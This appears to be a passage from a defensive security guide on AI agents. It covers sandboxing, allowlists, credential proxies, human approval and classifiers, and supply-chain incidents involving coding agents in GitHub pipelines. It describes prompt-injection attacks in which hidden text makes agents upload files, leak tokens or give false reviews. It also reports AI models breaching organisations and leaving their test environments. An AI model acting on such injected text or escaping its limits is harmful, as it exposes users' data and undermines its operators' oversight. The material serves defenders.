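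A sandbox doesn't restrict data that the host deliberately passes into it. If the model writes account data into a web address, the fetcher receives it as an ordinary argument, and at that point only a limit on the fetcher's outgoing requests can stop the data from leaving. Isolation also doesn't change what goes to the model provider. According to Claude Code's documentation, the provider still receives prompts and the files the agent reads.

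### An approved site that accepts uploads

The obvious network limit is an allowlist, a list of the only sites a program may contact. Anthropic used one for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, and the list had to include Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. Anthropic then received a report of an attack that used this permission. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy, the program that relayed and checked outgoing traffic, let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

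Anthropic now regards each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because it permits everything a program can do at that address. A reviewer should ask what each approved site lets visitors submit, and who can read it afterwards. Data can leave through file-sharing services, code-hosting sites and public forums, even if their owners are reputable.

Many proxies can't distinguish reading a page from uploading a file to the same site. The one built into Claude Code, for example, allows or blocks requests based on the hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods. To apply such rules to encrypted requests, the proxy has to decrypt them, so it has access to everything the agent sends and needs strong protection itself.

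Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and accepts only the token issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is allowed. Anthropic also notes that its custom proxy failed while the standard isolation software did not, and advises caution with home-made components. That advice is sensible, but an established proxy that checked only hostnames would have allowed the same upload.

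The support company can't make a courier's website accept only the company's tokens, but it can limit the requests sent there. Ordinary code, not the model, could build each tracking page's address from the number in the customer's order record, so the model couldn't hide account data in the address. The proxy could then permit only read requests to that page. This would not help with the error pages that customers link to, which could be anywhere on the web. The company could open those in a separate session without account access, or leave them to the staff.

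### Secrets the agent can use but not read

The database key, the email service's password, refresh tokens and signing keys should stay outside both the sandbox and the model's context window. That way, they can't be leaked from either place by an attacker, a careless user or a model that does more than it was asked.

The agent can still use a secret through a proxy that holds it. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers and publishes a change to GitHub, Anthropic describes these steps:

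1. The program inside the sandbox sends the change to a proxy outside, with a limited credential made for that proxy.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the change goes to the branch configured for the session.
3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

The support agent could send email in the same way. An attacker couldn't then copy the password and use it from another machine a week later, as the thief did with Drift's tokens. But a hostile ticket might still cause the agent to send a harmful message, because the proxy will use the password for any request that passes its checks, so the checks in the second step matter as much as where the company stores the password.

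A proxy can't protect the passwords that customers paste into tickets, since those are already in the text the agent has to read. The company's ticket system could mask strings with a recognisable format, such as cloud keys, before the agent reads the ticket, but it would miss some ordinary passwords.

### Verifying the isolation

A running sandbox may differ from the one its engineers drew in a diagram. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. A company that uses a sandbox should therefore check from inside it that forbidden files and addresses are out of reach, using harmless files and its own test server.

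Network limits need repeated checks because a software update or a new tool can open a connection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can get past its communication barriers and other safeguards. The NSA suggests scanning the network for tool servers with unregulated connections to the internet. Such a scan would also find servers that nobody told the security team about.

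Isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor. Business customers asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the answer was that the boundary confining the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

### When approval is meaningful

Some actions, such as sending the support agent's emails, have to pass through the boundary. A company can ask a person to approve them, but approval is a real check only if the person sees the actual action and its consequence, can judge it, and has time to refuse.

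Many approval prompts don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few had both problems). A prompt might show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does. For the support agent, "Send email?" would be nearly useless. The worker needs to see the full recipient address, the whole message, any attachments and the name of the customer whose records went into the email.

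*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may be outside the action itself. For example, an email containing a payment history looks normal, and the worker can't tell from reading it that the person who opened the ticket doesn't own the account, so the host has to add that information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts could also show whether an action is recoverable.

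Which actions people can judge depends on their job. Claude Code originally asked permission for every command because Anthropic reasoned that its users are mostly developers who can read commands. Anthropic did not expect the same of office workers, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. A support worker can judge whether a customer deserves an apology, but probably not whether a long web address contains encoded account data. The worker should therefore approve the email, and ordinary code should handle the address.

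It is easy to underestimate how long human approval takes. If each of the company's 2,000 daily tickets produced one email and a worker took 30 seconds to check it, the checks would take nearly 17 hours of work a day. If the company hasn't set aside those hours, approvals will become faster and less careful. Attackers may also exploit hurried reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

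The host must also verify that the approval came from the right person. Otherwise, an attacker who can fake an approval doesn't need to deceive anyone. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* in July that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension accepted clicks as the user's without checking that they were genuine. The Hacker News (2026) notes, however, that in the default mode a further approval box still protected the user's data.

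An approval should apply to one exact call. If the recipient or the text changes after the worker agrees, the host should ask again. The host also has to ask before anything runs. Anthropic fixed three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user consented.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The agent could work freely inside the sandbox and needed approval only to reach outside it. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, and sandboxing would probably save far fewer prompts for a support agent whose main job is to send email.

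Two of Anthropic's 2026 posts state that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a diligent reviewer would also approve. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. That difference may suggest carelessness, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which has nothing to do with safety.

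Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a prepared environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also using the study to support a change in its own product.

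Participants in an independent experiment were much more cautious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who saw a prompt for each action approved 96 of 238 actions that overstepped the agent's task, or 40.3%. The analysis was exploratory and covered only seven different actions. The refusal rate evidently depends a lot on the setting, so a company that relies on approval should measure its own by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the worker ought to refuse.

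In the same experiment, permission rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than prompts for each action did. The difference was 25 percentage points in the initial sample of 94 participants.

### Every action, irreversible actions or automated classification

**Approving every action** gives a person the chance to catch any problem, including ones nobody predicted. But each harmless prompt uses up attention needed for dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and finds that safety peaks when the system sends only some actions to them for approval. The best share depends on how quickly reviewers tire, so a company can't copy it from a study.

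**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** reserves human attention for the actions where a mistake would be worst. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions qualify. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, already makes such distinctions. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, it asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations.

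An action can look reversible when it isn't. Fetching a page can send out data in the address, which nobody can take back, even though it seems like reading. The agencies include outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need approval. For the fetcher, though, the company would do better to limit the addresses in code than to ask workers to approve each one.

**Automated classification** replaces the person with another model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Hostile text in a ticket therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the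 reason and may try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

| Test of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the 1,053 testers' sessions | Missed 11% |
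| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | Missed 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes, but it is also the least precise. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

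A company can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Auto mode's first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocks, which raises the miss rate to 17% but lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. If the support agent made 6,000 calls a day at these rates, the filter alone would wrongly block about 510 of them, and both stages together about 24. A company could reasonably use the filter alone for refunds and both stages for everything else.

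Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker evidence for the classifier. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models.

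Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. However, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that, from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent asks a person before it acts, and should check how the company has configured it.

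Some systems can undo an action if the approver rejects it. In the experiments in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), for example, the software rolls back a coding agent's rejected commands. This works for changes to files in a controlled environment, but not for an email that has already reached an outside recipient.

For the support agent, the company could let routine replies go to verified customers without approval, because ordinary code already fixes the recipient and the account. A classifier could check those replies for anything odd. A worker would approve emails that promise money, carry attachments or go to anyone other than a verified customer. If 5% of the 2,000 daily emails needed approval, a worker who spent two minutes on each of those 100 emails would need about three hours and 20 minutes a day.

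## AI coding agents in repositories and build pipelines

Coding agents read text from strangers and run commands, and some of them hold credentials that publish software. If a bug report deceives a coding agent, the harm can reach everyone who installs the software the agent works on, whereas a ticket that deceives the support agent harms the company's own customers.

Suppose the support company's engineers use a coding agent to maintain the support agent's code. The coding agent edits files in a repository and runs unattended in the build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish a program. On GitHub, these steps usually run in GitHub Actions, which starts a set of jobs, called a workflow, when somebody opens an issue or a pull request. An attacker who deceived the coding agent could have it delete the rule that fixes the recipient of each customer email, and the change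 would take effect in the next release.

### What a coding agent reads, holds and can send

| Part of the map | Example | What the security team should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Issues and comments | Anyone with an account can write them on a public repository |
| Untrusted input | Pull requests | Titles, branch names and file names can carry an attack, as well as the code |
| Untrusted input | Documentation | It includes instruction files that coding agents load automatically |
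| Untrusted input | Dependencies | Other projects write their text and code |
| Permission | Repository token | It may allow changes as well as reading |
| Permission | Cloud keys | They open systems far outside the repository |
| Permission | Publishing rights | They reach everyone who installs an update |
| Outbound channel | Commits | They may start further jobs |
| Outbound channel | Comments | Anyone can read them on a public repository |
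| Outbound channel | Packages | They carry code to other people's machines |
| Outbound channel | Network requests | They can go anywhere unless the job's network has limits |

If each credential counts as a private data store, the formula used for the support agent gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 potential theft paths, compared with four for the support agent with its web-page fetcher.

A maintainer who reads an issue before the agent does may still miss an attack hidden in an HTML comment, which GitHub never displays but most agents receive. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report filed in July 2026 with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The report looked ordinary on the website, but a hidden comment contained instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy the repository token to a place where a later step might reveal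 it.

### Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

The VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. On 13 July 2025, an outsider added malicious code, including a prompt, to the extension's public repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a repository token in the build configuration had permissions it should not have had. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, and no control stopped the release. TechRadar describes it as data-wiping code, but AWS found that a syntax error had prevented it from running, so customers were not harmed. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

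The attack on Nx, a set of build tools, did cause harm. On 26 August 2025, malicious versions of its packages appeared on npm. Strumpflohner recounts in *S1ngularity* that an attacker had first opened a pull request with shell commands in its title. A workflow that checked titles pasted this one into a script that ran with the repository's own permissions. The commands obtained a token that could change the repository. The attacker used it to start the publishing workflow with a replaced script, which sent out the npm publishing token. Nx had already removed the flawed workflow from its main branch, but an outdated branch still contained it.

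The malicious packages stayed on npm for about four hours. They searched users' machines for secrets, tried to use AI tools installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what they found to public repositories. Datadog Security Labs reports that more than 2,000 secrets leaked in the first phase. Two days later, according to StepSecurity, attackers used leaked GitHub credentials to make private repositories public. Nx no longer uses stored npm tokens. A person must now approve each release with a second login factor, and outside contributors need approval before the pipeline runs for them.

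In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that any GitHub user could trigger the workflow and that Claude could run shell commands, so an instruction in an issue's title could lead to commands running on the build machine. The workflow couldn't change the code, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases. Jobs reuse files from the cache to save time, so an attacker could plant files there that the nightly job would run with access to the publishing credentials.

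Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, reported it on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February, then removed the workflows within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed the OpenClaw assistant on users' machines without asking. Cline replaced the version after about eight hours. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads and quotes a researcher who considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

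Khan points out in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials had the same access as the production ones, so an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers. Cline has since removed the AI triage workflows, taken caches out of every workflow that handles publishing credentials, and stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

Cline is the only one of the three cases where a deceived agent seems to have let the attacker in, and the evidence for that is circumstantial. Rizwan explains how someone could have stolen the token but doesn't establish how this attacker did. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the suspected attacker opened and closed a series of test issues on 31 January, before Khan's publication, which fits an attack through the triage agent.

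### Larger cases in 2026

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw, which calls itself an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, attacked at least seven repositories. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, states in one place that it ran code in at least four of them and in another that it did so in at least six. Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, was damaged most. One of its workflows ran the attacker's code, which had access to a powerful token. The attacker used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and put a suspicious file on an extension marketplace.

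In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and the malware spread to other suppliers' packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes a route similar to the one used against Cline. The attackers abused a workflow that outsiders could trigger, poisoned a cache, and took a short-lived publishing token from the memory of a running job. TanStack had no stored npm token for them to steal. The malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of which workflow built them.

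A campaign that began on 10 November affected many more repositories. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports 4,837 compromised accounts, test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, and stolen secrets from more than 1,800. The malware also collected tokens for AI tools, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It changed access rules in victims' AWS and Azure accounts too, and those changes remain even after victims replace their passwords and keys.

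The attackers ran their own code in badly configured workflows or logged in with stolen credentials. None of the reports attributes the theft to a deceived model. A team whose only defense was detecting prompt injection would have been exposed to all three attacks.

### Attempts and demonstrations

Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own triage, review or build agent, and one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow first. When the researchers replayed the attacks offline on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked after the researchers stripped out HTML comments.

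These numbers are reassuring for an obscure project, but less so for a popular one that a careful attacker might study. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would not have counted instructions in plain view, and stripping comments would not remove them.

Vulnerable workflows are much more common than attacks on them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI. The researchers' software flagged 519, and manual review confirmed 496 (3.7% of the total) as exploitable. In 419 of the 496, a later script used the model's output unsafely. For example, a workflow might ask a model with no tools to summarise an issue, then paste the summary into a shell command. A reviewer who checks only which tools the model can call would miss this vulnerability.

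One reusable component appears in 393 of the 496 cases, so many cases probably repeat the same few mistakes. Most of the cases could change something on GitHub, but that includes minor changes, such as adding a wrong label, as well as edits to a repository. Wang and colleagues also found that only 21 of 1,033 reusable AI components let a project restrict who may trigger them.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attacks in real GitHub workflows, using temporary repositories and agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one serious attack worked on each of the four. The most dangerous kind used the instruction files that coding agents load from a project's folder. A job that fetches a stranger's pull request may also fetch the stranger's version of these files, which the agent then treats as the project owner's instructions.

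Both attacks of this kind succeeded against seven of the nine models tested. Six of the nine resisted every attack placed in an issue or a pull request's description, apart from one that only runs up costs, which the researchers counted separately. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds, but no successes in five runs per attack is still consistent with an attack success rate of up to about 43%. AgentDojo's simulation missed 10 of the 14 attack routes that worked in live tests, because it does not reproduce the files and credentials on a build machine.

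Other teams have demonstrated attacks without reporting any victims. In *GitLost*, Levi used an issue in a public repository to make GitHub's Agentic Workflows reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found flaws in issue workflows for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and also found more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations. The suppliers have issued fixes.

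Tests of AI code editors, and of coding agents that developers run on their own machines, usually cover only one or two products. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, which tried 314 attacks on GitHub Copilot and Cursor through instruction files and got them to execute malicious commands up to 84% of the time. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on Claude Code and Codex. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the user asked the agent to check an open-source project for security problems. The project's documentation presented a malicious script as part of the project's routine checks, and the agent ran it without asking the user because the automatic approval mode classified the script as safe.

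AWS has acknowledged flaws in its own editors too. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) reports that the agent in both products could run certain commands on a malicious file without a person's confirmation. The first flaw in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) let commands in a project's configuration files run as soon as a user opened the project and agreed to trust it. It was in a component shared by Amazon Q's plugins for four families of editors. These results can't show what share of all editors is vulnerable, because researchers tend to choose popular products and publish the attacks that succeed.

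### A pipeline that separates reading from publishing

The support company can let an agent sort public bug reports without giving strangers a route to its releases.

1. A triage job reads the issue. It has no secrets, no write access and no shell, and it shares no cache with other jobs. The model fills in a short form, choosing the type of problem and its urgency from fixed lists.
2. A separate job, which may add labels, receives the form. Ordinary code rejects any value that isn't on the lists. The issue number comes from GitHub's record of the event, so the model can't redirect the label to another issue. This job runs no model and never reads the issue's text.
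3. The agent's instruction files, the workflow files and the build scripts come from the main branch, never from a pull request. A named maintainer has to approve any change to them.
4. Only the release job can publish. It requests a credential that expires within minutes and works only for that workflow on the main branch, and it builds the package without a cache that other jobs can write to.
5. A person reviews the changes and the finished package, and approves that exact version before the release job receives its credential.

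An attacker who deceives the triage model can then do little more than choose a wrong label. Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the maintainer's prompt, but the agent still reads it, so the limits in the first step are still needed.

An agent that writes fixes needs more care, because the safe changes to a program can't all be listed in advance. The agent can work on a copy of the code in a sandbox and return a proposed change. A separate job with no access to secrets then runs the tests, and a person reviews the change before it enters the main branch.

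The published accounts suggest where this design would have broken each chain.

| Incident | Earliest break | Later safeguard | What would not have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | A build token without write access | A person reviewing the release | Short-lived publishing credentials, because the normal release process published the code |
| Nx | Checking titles in a job without secrets or write access | Short-lived credentials, issued only after approval | Approval in the pipeline while a stored token could bypass it |
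| Cline | Triage without a shell or a shared cache | Short-lived credentials, which would have left no old token to forget | Protected instruction files, because the attack used an issue title |
| Trivy | Running outsiders' code without secrets | A token with narrower permissions | Short-lived publishing credentials, because the attacker used a repository token |
| TanStack | Keeping outsiders' jobs away from the release cache | A person inspecting the finished package | Short-lived credentials, because the attackers took one while it was valid |
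| November campaign | Releasing secrets only to approved jobs on the main branch | Fewer long-lived secrets to steal | A separate triage job, because the attackers already had accounts with write access |

A reviewer would have needed to inspect the TanStack package itself to catch the attack, because the attackers inserted their code into the published files. A person who read only the source code on the main branch could have approved the release in good faith.

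Some of these protections are easy to add and barely disrupt ordinary work. Isbarov and colleagues tested several against nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks. Stopping the job from leaving its repository token on disk, a one-line change, blocked three attacks and left all five tasks working. Also restricting the agent's tools and removing instruction files blocked seven attacks and left four tasks working. Refusing to run the agent for unknown contributors as well blocked all nine attacks but left only three tasks working. Five tasks are too few to predict how much these protections would disrupt any particular project, and a public project may not want to turn newcomers away.

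### Can an AI reviewer check the coding agent's work?

This design requires a person to read a lot of code, so a team may prefer to have a second AI review what the first one wrote. If hostile text deceived the coding agent in 5% of attempts and the reviewer missed 5% of bad changes, a bad change would get through in 0.25% of attempts, provided the two failures were independent. But the reviewer may read the same issue, code comments and instruction files as the coding agent. If whatever deceives the coding agent also deceives the reviewer, the rate stays at 5%.

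An attacker can also target the reviewer. In one of the *GitInject* tests, a pull request added a deliberately flawed security module and an instruction file claiming that another team would review that kind of code. Claude followed the file and left the flaw out of its review, but found the flaw when the file was absent. Removing the reviewer's ability to merge changes didn't solve the problem, because the maintainers would still have received a misleading review.

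The reviewer did much better in a real attack. During the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker twice replaced a project's instruction file, trying to make the project's AI reviewer commit a change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts, refused, and warned the maintainers. Sharma notes that the workflow's tool limits would have blocked the commit even if the model had complied. Those limits would not have prevented the false approval, because the reviewer was allowed to post comments.

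An attack can also pass from one agent to another in the same pipeline. In Novee's demonstration with Codex, a deceived agent left a file that influenced a second agent. Nakibly and Babo found that many projects coordinate their agents through hidden markers in public threads, and that 47 of those markers, in 10 projects, recorded approvals or bypassed checks. Anyone who can comment could write a similar marker. Pipelines should therefore take approvals from GitHub's record of who approved what, never from text in a thread.

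An AI reviewer is still worth having if it can raise an alarm or block a change but can't approve one. The company should load the reviewer's instructions from the main branch and show it the changed code without the issue or the coding agent's explanation. The reviewer doesn't need access to secrets or a shell. An attacker can still leave messages for it in code comments, so even when it finds no problems, people should spend just as long reviewing anything that touches credentials, workflow files or the rules that restrict the support agent.

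## How to review a proposed agent integration

When the product team asks for a web-page fetcher, the security team has to decide whether its usual review is enough. Official advice seems to conflict. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to handle AI security within their established cyber security frameworks, while the NSA writes that agents introduce risks that established strategies "do not adequately address".

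### How far the official advice conflicts

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership published a joint guide that sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (how faults spread between connected components) and accountability (how hard it is to trace what caused an action). The guide also recommends practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The agencies want to use existing frameworks because an agent still runs on ordinary hardware, communicates over ordinary networks and faces many of the same threats as other IT systems.

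The NSA is one of the six agencies. Its own document, also from May, covers only MCP and refers readers to the joint guide for agents in general. The passage that seems to contradict the joint guide also says that authentication, authorisation and input validation are still necessary. The NSA's specific concerns are that agents can call new tools while running, that one agent may accept another's output without checking it, and that a long-lived context window can mix data from different tasks.

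The joint guide concedes much of this, stating that rules designed for people don't always work for agents and that analysing components one at a time is insufficient. So the two documents mostly answer different questions, with the guide covering which process should handle agents and the NSA document describing what that process lacks. Errico and colleagues also combine the two positions. They argue that NIST's AI risk framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, have no specific controls for tools that an agent calls while running, but they map their own proposed controls to those frameworks so that companies can add them to existing compliance programmes.

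The documents still differ on how much has to change. The NSA says that fixing one interface at a time won't solve these problems and that the whole lifecycle needs reworking, from the protocol's design to long-term monitoring. A company reviewing one tool can't redesign MCP, but it can keep its existing review and add questions about how tools combine and what a deceived model could do. A separate review board for AI would be riskier, because each team might assume the other had checked the fetcher's credentials.

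### Should agents get only low-risk tasks?

The joint guide recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If reviewers followed this literally, they would reject the proposed integration immediately and shut down the existing support agent too.

The agencies argue that, until standards and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. A simple rule also works when a reviewer misses a route for attack. ASD (2026), which led the joint guide, reports that in July OpenAI's models left their test environment, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software, and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum hacking ability, so the incident is weak evidence of how a support agent would normally behave, but it is still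 a reason for a company to be less confident in its own sandbox.

However, other advice in the same guide makes little sense if agents never do sensitive work. The agencies recommend gradually increasing an agent's access and autonomy, issuing credentials for privileged actions only when needed, and having a person approve high-impact actions. CISA (2026), a US agency that co-wrote the guide, leaves the low-risk rule out of its summary of the main recommendations and asks organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. In its July statement, ASD encourages organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It also expects agents to help defend networks, which is sensitive work.

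The subject of a task is also a poor guide to the harm an agent could do. Cline's triage agent sorted public bug reports, which sounds harmless, but it shared a cache with a job that held publishing credentials. An agent that can read one customer's payments and write only to that customer is arguably safer. A strict ban may also be hard to enforce because, as Errico and colleagues point out, MCP lets employees connect tools without involving an engineer.

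The rule is more useful as a default. A new agent would get only low-risk, non-sensitive work unless a named manager accepts a written exception showing that enforced limits keep the worst outcome small. Under such an exception, the company could let the support agent read payments only for the customer whose ticket it is handling.

### Is an agent needed, and what does it already have?

The joint guide contains dozens of recommendations but doesn't rank them or apply them to a case. An eight-step review can cover the most important ones.

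The reviewer first asks whether the task needs an agent. The agencies suggest considering every kind of solution, including dropping a process that has little value. Suppose last month's tickets contained about 160 links a day to courier tracking pages, nearly all of them for three couriers, and 20 a day to error pages.

Neither kind of link requires an agent that can browse. The company already has each parcel number in its order records, so ordinary code can look up the parcel's status with the courier. For errors, the company can ask customers to paste the message into the ticket form. The pasted text could be hostile, but it would arrive in a ticket, which the agent already reads. If customers still send 20 links a day, a worker who spends a minute on each will need 20 minutes a day.

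In the second step, the reviewer must list the tools, data, model and suppliers for the whole agent, not just the new part. For the support agent, the list includes the three existing tools, the ticket and account databases, the model's dated version, the host, and the libraries the new tool would use. The NSA recommends recording versions, patch history and known security concerns. Ideally, the list also includes any other system that acts on the agent's output.

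If the product team proposes an outside supplier's tool server, the reviewer needs to know who maintains it. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. A listing in the official MCP registry is little assurance. When Errico and colleagues examined the registry's rules, a supplier only had to prove ownership of a GitHub repository or a web domain, and nobody reviewed the code or scanned it for malware.

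### What could a deceived model still do?

The third step is to map how untrusted text could reach private data and then an outbound channel. The general fetcher raises the number of potential theft paths from one to four, because it both brings in text and sends out web addresses. In its advice on data zones, the NSA suggests grouping tools that handle public data and keeping them apart from tools that handle sensitive records. The requested fetcher would instead put a public web tool in the same context window as customers' accounts.

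A parcel-status tool can avoid adding any paths if the model writes no part of the request and the tool returns just a date and one of a few fixed statuses, such as "in transit" or "delivered", and discards everything else the courier sends. The courier learns only that someone asked about a parcel it is already carrying.

In the fourth step, the reviewer compares what each tool is allowed to do with what the task requires. For example, the support agent might still use one shared service account.

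| Tool | Permission held or requested | What the task needs | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Every ticket | The current ticket | Limit access to that ticket |
| Account lookup | Read access to every account | The account behind the ticket | Use a short-lived token for one record |
| Email sender | Any recipient | The verified customer | Set the recipient in ordinary code |
| Web-page fetcher | Any web address | The status of one parcel | Replace it with the parcel-status tool |

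Three of the four problems existed before the request. If the reviewer looked only at the fetcher and refused it, an attacker could still use a ticket to make the company's agent email out any customer's records.

The reviewer should also check whether the agent can change its own permissions or pass them to another agent. The joint guide recommends forbidding agents from changing their own permissions, and letting them pass on permissions without approval only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

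In the fifth step, the reviewer assumes an attacker has deceived the model and identifies the worst action the agent could still take. With the general fetcher and the shared account, a malicious ticket could make the agent look up one customer after another and send their details in requests to the attacker's website.

Researchers have carried out a similar attack on a test system. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how the security company Zenity built a customer-service agent modelled on McKinsey's. The agent read incoming email, looked up the customer's history and emailed the most suitable consultant. Zenity's researchers used prompt injection to find out which tools and data the agent had, and then to make it retrieve private customer records and send them out with its own email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem in Copilot Studio,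 the product Zenity had used, but MITRE notes that differently worded injections may still work.

The joint guide recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, for finding harms of this kind. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause them, so they can find a harmful combination even when every component works as designed. A small company may not have time for the full method, but it can start from a loss ("a stranger gets our customers' payment records") and ask which sequence of permitted calls would produce it.

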